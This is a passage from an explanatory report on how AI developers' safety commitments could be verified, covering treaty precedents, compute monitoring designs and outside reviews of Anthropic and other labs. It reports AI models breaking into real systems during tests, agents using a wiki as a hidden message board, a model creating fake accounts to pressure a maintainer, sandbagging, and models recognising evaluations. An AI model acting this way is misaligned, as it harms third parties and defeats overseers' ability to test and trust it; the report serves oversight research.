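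| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| Open Skies | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A worldwide ban on biological weapons | 18.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons, but its members never agreed on a system of inspections. Open Skies scored above the average for high-risk treaties, although it limits no weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry" between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were equally able and willing to demand strict checks from each other.

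The scores are less precise than they look. The team chose the weights itself, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and it built a tool that lets users change them. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one treaty scores 90 for its number of mechanisms and 50 for access, while another scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, the first treaty leads by 70 to 60. If access counts double, the second leads by about 67 to 63.

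The method can mislead because a broad right stated in one sentence may be more intrusive than a dozen narrow ones. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, although it gives observers from its main members access to every part of Antarctica at any time. START I, by contrast, needed many detailed procedures because its inspectors worked among secret weapons that each side was allowed to keep.

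These studies were also done quickly. They came out of a two-day event in April 2026, for which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Research Sprint* (2026) invited small teams to produce a blog post, a policy brief or a chart. One study lists the SALT talks among the achievements of independent inspection, although the resulting agreements relied on each side's own satellites. The underlying database is more substantial and has a published code book, but it covers only 31 agreements. The mechanisms within one treaty are not independent cases, because the same negotiators designed them together. A handful of American-Soviet treaties can therefore supply much of the evidence about bilateral inspection.

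The larger problem for like-minded states is that the strongest bilateral treaties were mostly between rivals. Friends may write weak verification rules because they see little need for strong ones, so a low score does not show that strict inspection among friends would fail. High scores between rivals do not show that it would succeed either, because friends have less reason to insist on access and may hesitate to accuse each other. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval also affects how much monitoring states agree to. When leaders or political conditions change, states that had relied on informal understandings tend to adopt lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while states that expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. If that is right, a group of friends is likely to ask for strict checks only after it begins to doubt one of its members.

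## Engineering studies of what could be checked at an AI developer

If a group of AI developers began to doubt one of its members, it would have no field record to draw on when designing inspections. Most of the available checks are only designs, and the few prototypes have run on single chips or small models. Three reports survey the field. Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks in July 2025. In the same month, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined which AI agreements governments could verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024) worked through three sample goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024 and again in June 2025. All three reports concern treaties between governments, but companies own much of the equipment that would be inspected.

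### From a norm to a checkable claim

A promise to "develop AI responsibly" gives inspectors nothing to measure. Baker and colleagues restate such rules as properties of a developer's models, data and code. The table shows three possible norms restated this way. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which largely determine how it responds.

| Claim | What inspectors have to establish | Main difficulty |
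|---|---|---|
| No training run above a stated size | How much computation each large job used, and that no job is missing from the log | Showing that something did not happen |
| This model was tested before release | Which weights the test ran on, when, and with what result | Judging whether the test was any good |
| The released model is the one that was tested | That the weights answering users are the weights that took the test | Developers keep changing their models |

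Engineers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that is the agreed limit, and that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The run would take about 42 million chip-hours, or 87 days on 20,000 chips, and inspectors can count chips and days much more easily than operations.

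A limit on the size of training runs is hard to verify because the developer may have left a run out of its log, so inspectors have to account for all its large-scale computing, including work unrelated to training. A rule requiring a test before release is easier to verify, because inspectors only need good evidence about that test. But the rule would still let a company use an untested model internally for months.

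Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the IAEA's, which checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. For AI, this becomes four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it obeyed the rule, whether known data centres did anything else, and whether the developer has undeclared chips. Anyone trying to cheat would do so wherever the inspectors' checks were weakest among these four.

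### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers can spread one training run across several sites, while only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would register new chips at the factory and count older ones where they are installed. They would then use cameras and repeat visits to confirm that the chips had not moved. Baker and colleagues suggest following a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips that report their own location could replace some visits.

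Inspectors could use such a count to enforce a cap on the number of chips a company may own, but not to learn what the chips are doing. They would still have to decide which chips to count. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much processing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, so a rule covering a few dozen AI chips would soon apply to ordinary consumers. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

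On a visit, inspectors could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately. The initial count would be a large job. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023.

A visit may reveal the layout of a site, and a register of locations could help an attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which would make later visits easier to accept. Managed access of the kind Britain and Norway rehearsed could protect much of the other sensitive information, because inspectors can count chips without reading what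 is on them.

### Measuring power and network traffic

An electricity meter on a server shows when its chips are active, but it is a poor guide to how much they compute, because a chip may achieve less than 1 per cent of its theoretical speed on one job and around 90 per cent on another. The weather also affects speed. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

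Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which works like the material balance at a uranium plant. Inspectors measure total active chip-hours, then calculate how many the declared jobs should have needed if the developer ran them efficiently. If the declared jobs account for 38 million of 40 million chip-hours, the developer has to explain the other 2 million.

More detailed electrical measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it for 23.4 hours. From some of the recordings, software learned what permitted activity (running a finished model or standing idle) looked like, and it flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training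 disguised in five ways. Running continuously for a day, it found all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

The method's main advantage over those in two other studies from 2026 is that it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson reports that the software in those studies learned from labelled examples and recognised AI training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. Detection fell as low as 43 per cent against some kinds of disguise that the software had not seen before.

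Kimpson's method depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly during idle periods, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. Other flaws made the monitor miss training without raising an alarm. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by testing the monitor on a known sample of training. A working monitor flagged the whole sample, while one that had silently failed flagged 0.17 per cent of it.

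The experiment used a model with 168 million weights, about 3,000 times smaller than the one in the example above. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 2,300 alarms an hour in a data centre with 20,000 chips, though the real rate could be quite different because this estimate is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a run near the limit would set off thousands of monitors together, but nobody has tested that at full scale.

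Network traffic also helps distinguish training from answering users' questions, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to restrict chips that a developer has set aside for answering questions. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within each group and slow connections to the outside that can carry text but can't support large-scale training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the developer's code.

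Recording the traffic itself is harder, because a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving inspectors only fingerprints of the traffic. A device on the cables in and out of a data centre would calculate a hash of each piece of data, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would store the data and the inspectors would receive the hashes. Later the inspectors could pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

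In this design, splitters in the optical fibre let the developer see everything that goes to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust a processor the other has supplied. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design would make it difficult to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but it would not detect the work itself. Guards or cameras would still have to make sure that no other connection existed.

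### Repeating a sample of the work

Meters and taps can show that a developer's account is plausible. To find out whether a declared training run really produced a particular model, inspectors can repeat parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, does this in four steps:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the weights at the start and end and a list of the data used.
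2. It publishes a hash that covers all the saved files, so it cannot change them later.
3. A random draw selects some of the segments. The draw uses a number that did not exist when the developer published the hash, so nobody could have known which segments would come up.
4. Inspectors load the starting weights, repeat the training steps and measure how far their result is from the recorded one.

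The developer can delete the segments that the draw passes over, which keeps storage manageable.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. It is meant for customers who pay another company to do this work. In tests at a scale of 1.5 billion weights, its protocol rejected false progress reports, skipped training steps and a swapped batch of data. The researchers caution that the tests do not prove that the protocol works. A frontier model may also be hundreds of times larger.

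Repeating a segment of training rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance that allows for honest variation but still exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the honest variation was small compared with the signs of a false record. They also list many other tests for records fabricated to pass the check, but nobody knows which combination would be enough. In some newer training methods, the model generates its own training data as it learns, so inspectors cannot require a random data order fixed beforehand.

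This check exposes more secrets than any other, because inspectors need the weights, the data and the code, which are most of what a competitor would want to steal. The usual proposal is a separate data centre that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply and secure the chips, while the developer controls what leaves the building, ideally only a verdict. Harack and colleagues would put the data centre on neutral ground. The data centre would serve the same purpose as the box with the green and red lights in warhead inspections, but would have to run much more complicated calculations on far more valuable data. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for building one among the problems that still need research.

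### How much a declared data centre could hide

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if one record in a thousand is false. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much computing a developer could hide. If the data centre with 20,000 chips runs for 90 days, it provides 43.2 million chip-hours, slightly more than a training run at the limit needs. Suppose the developer logs the work in records of one chip-hour each, and that repeating the work in a false record always exposes it. The table shows how many false records would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

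| Share of the work repeated | Records repeated | False chip-hours needed for a 95% chance of detection | As a share of a run at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 432 | 300,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 4,320 | 30,000 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 43,200 | 3,000 | 0.007% |

Even the smallest sample would probably expose a developer that had disguised 1 per cent of a forbidden run as something else. If inspectors recognised only half of the false records they repeated, they would need to repeat about twice as many.

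Inspectors depend on compute accounting to find work that the developer never logged, but this method is much less precise. If their estimate of the chip-hours needed for the declared work is accurate only to within 5 per cent, 2.16 million chip-hours could go unexplained. That is 72 times the amount for the false records in the middle row of the table, and about 5 per cent of a run at the limit. The unexplained chip-hours at twenty such data centres would be enough for a whole run.

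To reduce that margin, inspectors would need better estimates of how efficiently the chips can run each kind of job, not more sampling. But engineers often find ways to make jobs faster. Suppose inspectors assume that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, but the developer has raised this to 44 per cent. Work that appears to fill the data centre then leaves 3.9 million chip-hours free. Inspectors can avoid being fooled by assuming a high efficiency, but then an honest developer with slower software will seem to have unexplained chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers to improve their software, which would mean passing technology to a competitor.

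### What efficient training does to a size limit

Better training methods also make a fixed limit less useful. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could train a model as capable as one at today's limit with one-eighth of the operations. The 20,000 chips would need 11 days instead of 87, and the run would be legal. During the fifth year, or sooner if chips also became faster, the 5 per cent that inspectors could not account for would be enough to train such a model.

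The members could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to cover smaller data centres and more companies, with less room for error. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build the same thing. Restricting the production of chips, and perhaps the largest experiments on training methods, would gain more time but would be costly.

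Training compute indicates a model's danger only indirectly. In March 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work, published a guide to their survey. The guide, *Summary*, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart chose the size of the initial training run as their measure partly because it is easy to analyse, but they note that an agreement might also have to cover later training and the computing a model uses while it answers.

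### Confirming which model was tested

Inspectors can use a hash to check that a released model is the one that was tested. A computer calculates a hash of the weights when the test begins, then signs it together with the test result. The machines that later answer users calculate a hash of the weights they have loaded. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same. Inspectors don't need to see the weights, provided they can trust the machines that produce the hashes.

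A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, is meant to supply that trust. It runs only code that both sides have approved and releases only the result, so it can also keep a test's questions secret from the developer. Some AI chips already have one, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried the approach in a pilot with the developer Anthropic. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of such checks to be available soon but doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

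The record of similar technology supports their doubt. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security features of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Flaws in the hardware usually remain for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

As a second check, inspectors could rerun a random sample of users' questions on the tested model and compare the answers with those the users received. Baker and colleagues think a developer could make answers exactly reproducible by recording its random choices, keeping questions in their original batches and doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. They estimate that storing the questions would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of answering them. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since some companies offer customers a service that keeps no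 data. Large customers could instead store their own questions and provide them on request.

Comparing hashes is an unreliable way to tell whether a released model behaves like the tested one. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The same weights, with a matching hash, can also behave quite differently if the developer changes the instructions that accompany each question or removes a filter. Anyone drafting a norm that the released model must be the tested one therefore has to specify whether instructions and filters count as part of the model, and how large a change requires a new test.

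### Asking the people who did the work

Large AI projects involve many people who could notice a breach. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to its first Gemini models. These totals probably leave out many data-centre builders and suppliers, who would be more likely to know about hidden chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest that developers send relevant employees, at regular intervals, to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so an employer could not tell who had reported something. Each employee would read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. The two sides would agree on the questions beforehand to keep trade secrets out of the conversation.

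The declarations would give employees specific claims to contradict. An engineer may not know that a training run was too large, but would recognise a false statement about how many chips the team had used. People can also reveal a breach unintentionally in interviews if their accounts conflict.

Such programmes need no new technology and have precedents in financial and tax enforcement. Nobody knows how reliable they would be against a company that confined a breach to a few loyal people. Confining a breach in this way may become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although managers and data centre staff would probably remain.

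### Honest test results

The checks on computing are much better at measuring how much computing a company does than at judging its conduct. Suppose a company tests a new model ten times for its ability to help make a biological weapon, gets one reassuring result and publishes only that one. If each test takes 500 chip-hours, all ten use about 0.01 per cent of the quarter's computing in the example above. The chip count is correct, the training run was below the limit and the published result is genuine, so an inspector who looked only at the totals would find nothing wrong.

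A trusted execution environment could help if it signed and numbered every test, because any missing results would then leave a gap in the numbering. But the rule would also have to define what counts as a test, since engineers try out models constantly during development. Even a complete set of results would not show whether the questions were hard enough, or whether managers had ignored a worrying answer. Employees and internal messages are better evidence of that than any monitoring device.

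The quality of the tests is a separate problem. According to MIRI's summary, AI capabilities in 2026 were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, as an open problem. If a model does this, the developer might report the score honestly and still mislead everyone. Baker and colleagues likewise separate whether a model scored below a threshold from whether such a score means the model is safe.

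### How the three reports differ

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Rules on work that uses thousands of chips for months | Five families of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI | Locating chips, ruling out large training runs, authenticating tests |
| Assumed opponent | A state determined to hide a breach | A state that uses AI for its most secret work | A well-resourced state |
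| Available soonest | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Sharing or pooling resources; some use of existing chip security | Physical inspections |
| Time needed for the rest | No overall timetable | Rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort | One design for an add-on monitoring processor in under two years; years of research for most methods |

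Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that training methods will improve quickly, that armies and spies will use AI, and that treaties may have to cover even those secret uses. They still conclude that governments could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years. They estimate that monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months to design and install, while new features inside the chips would take several years. The estimate of several months looks optimistic given the parts that Baker and colleagues think engineers still have to invent, including software that can tell from network traffic whether a cluster did only its declared work.

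The reports differ more clearly on which evidence to rely on. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and interviews could each, in principle, detect any breach, though they are unsure how well. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. Harack and colleagues consider staff too unreliable, and too likely to expose secrets, for an agreement to depend on them alone. They put more hope in the security features of existing chips, which Baker and colleagues think are unlikely to withstand a serious attack. An agreement that had to start next year would probably need to combine inspections with interviews, even if its designers had doubts about either.

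Agreement among the reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same small group of people produced them. Miles Brundage contributed to both July 2025 reports, and Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford one. Funding has been small too, and all the time estimates assume a far greater effort. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of monitoring devices, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for a broader range of hardware.

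All three reports also assume a harder opponent than a group of companies would usually face. Baker and colleagues consider a government that can make the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the developer coordinate their lies. A developer that breaks a voluntary norm may have no such help. If it rents its computing, the cloud provider already bills it by the chip-hour and could confirm the total from its own records. Google, however, designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so inspectors would have to get much of the evidence about its computing from Google itself.

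## The record of AI developers under outside scrutiny

Outsiders have checked frontier developers by reading what the companies publish, testing their models and, since October 2026, working inside one company's offices. Nobody has yet used chip meters or network taps to hold a frontier developer to a safety rule. Much of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders review them, so this evidence may not be typical of companies that disclose less.

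### What companies report about themselves

A safety framework states a company's rules. In a risk report, the company describes what it has learned about its models and argues that they are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July in 186 pages. It deals with misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also covers "Model 2", which Anthropic had not released and which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model available outside the company.

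Anthropic disclosed several failures in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous uses, and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures, including an episode in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. These disclosures make the rest of the report more believable, because a company that only wanted to look good would have left them out. But readers still can't tell what is missing from the report, and sometimes the company can't either.

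Preparing for outside review led Anthropic to find a security incident that its own search had missed. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had not covered. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search that followed, covering about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found no further cases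 as serious.

Other disclosures came late. OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. The incident became public in September 2026, but according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), OpenAI apparently knew about it many months earlier.

Companies can also change the rules they report on. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised the change, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying the release of Mythos. His examples are reasonable evidence of the company's intentions,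 but they don't answer the objection about verification. If a company can drop a promise when it becomes burdensome, a record of perfect compliance proves little about what it would give up for safety.

### Scores for keeping promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had accepted in 2023 and 2024. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and awarded points for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half.

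The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. It is unlikely that the eleven did nothing to protect such valuable files. Some probably had good reasons not to describe their defences, and undisclosed defences earned no credit under the rubric. GAO had the same difficulty with supplier-group members that had never reported refusing a licence, because their silence could mean several things.

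The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, uses expert judgement instead. For its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a panel graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The panel could recognise a poor plan that would have earned credit on a checklist simply because it existed. But the panel's grades depend more on the choice of experts, and a company could raise its grade by answering the questionnaire more fully.

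Both studies are useful for finding promises that companies have not visibly kept. The researchers had no access to internal records, so a high score mostly shows that a company has described its conduct well.

### Legal duties and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this voluntary reporting mandatory. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties, which companies can meet by following a code of practice.

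| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | General-purpose models; the strictest duties normally start above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main safety documents | Published framework; report on each new model; summaries for the state of risks from internal use | Evaluations and risk assessments, available to the European Commission |
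| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but the company must explain what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. The law does not require an outside audit, and it leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, which has a reason to promise less because breaking a promise can lead to a fine. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for the law. Calvin called it weaker than the company's main framework and objected that it had no binding provisions on internal use of models.

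The whistleblower protections may matter more, given an insider's role in the Toshiba Machine case. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on the company's response. But this definition would not have covered Hitori Kumagai, the trading-firm employee who exposed the propeller-machine sale, and it would not cover a data-centre builder who knew about undeclared chips. California's general whistleblower law gives other employees some protection, mainly when they report illegal conduct.

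Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. The European Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. It is too early to know whether these protections will bring serious breaches to light.

### The Commission's planned investigations

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had not announced them by 5 December.

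The cases may depend on an exemption for research. The AI Act does not apply to the research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the break-ins happened during such work. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, however, treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the developers of the most capable models have to manage serious risks throughout that life.

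If the lawyers are right, the Commission could inspect a model that customers use but not the company's tests of a stronger, unreleased model. This would exclude Model 2 and any other model that a company uses only to speed up its own research, unless another part of the law covered them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full and redacted drafts of its report, so the reviewers knew what the public would not see. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers read five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

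A review in May showed why it helps to have outsiders check a developer's evidence. Anthropic had argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. They said they would probably have rejected the conclusion if they had only Anthropic's evidence. They accepted it because METR's own tests supported it and there was no public sign that the model had automated a major field of research.

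The review of the August report's section on misalignment came out on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They read Anthropic's internal version of the report and used no other evidence from the company. Anthropic had the power to veto publication or remove passages but did neither, although the reviewers made small changes after hearing its comments.

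Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They reached that view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do the worst kinds of damage, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to its methods for training models to behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

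This is much less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. A company that relies on its models' limitations needs a new argument each time the models improve, and METR has had trouble measuring those limitations. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June, before its release, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. The 38 tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't automate demanding, weeks-long research projects, but based this partly on trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

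The October reviewers also found that secrecy had made the public version of the report more reassuring by keeping out examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

### Employee-like access and what Anthropic withheld

Anthropic changed the terms on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and can use many of its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

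Two reports published on 5 November drew on this wider access. One, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has tested for them. The reviewers could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

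The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that the risk had been low in July. But METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold the company had set for automated research. Anthropic and METR had access to much of the same evidence, so their disagreement suggests that the threshold was too vague to settle whether the company had kept its promise. The missile regime's limits on payload and range leave much less room for such disagreement.

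The redactions create the same problem that Coe and Vaynman found between rival states, except that the secrets are commercial rather than military. The other developers most need evidence that Anthropic is keeping to a common norm, but they are also the ones Anthropic most wants to hide it from. METR can tell them its verdict and how much of the evidence is missing, but they have to trust its judgement for the rest.

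### Whether the inspector is independent

Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this comparison is badly misleading because METR lacks the necessary independence, staff and authority. METR disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties.

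The point about authority seems the strongest. A bank supervisor answers to the state and keeps its right to enter even if the bank dislikes the findings, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. The social ties are also a weakness, though they are hard to avoid in a small profession. ABACC's inspectors have similar ties to the plants they visit, but the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a second opinion. METR has no equivalent partner with a legal right of access.

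METR published sharp criticism while Anthropic still had a veto, which is evidence that it doesn't simply tell the company what it wants to hear. Anthropic has also said that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it, and that it is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Using several evaluators makes it harder for one friendly organisation to shape the overall assessment, but Anthropic still chooses them all.

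METR came closer to serving as a common inspector in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of agents used inside the companies. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether such agents might escape their developers' control. METR tested internal models and could read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except as noted in the report.

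Like ABACC's secretariat, the arrangement let competitors show a third party things they would not show one another, and let that party compare them. But the exercise studied a risk rather than checking compliance with a rule, and each company could decline to take part next time.

### Tests by government institutes

Developers give Britain's AI Security Institute access to their models for testing. In a 2026 hacking exercise, the institute had Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure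 the project's maintainer.

The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. In October it published a further investigation at the same time as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two analyses are valuable because the developer and the institute could each have been tempted to blame the other. Anthropic had earlier told Congress in a letter that its own break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but it later walked back the letter.

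When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test. Evaluators have the same problem as Munich's ticket inspectors if a model can recognise an evaluation.

An institute that tests a model learns how it behaves, but to judge the company it would also have to see what the company knew before release and whether managers followed their framework. Outsiders know even less about the American government's approach. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. Developers elsewhere therefore cannot adopt it.

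### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

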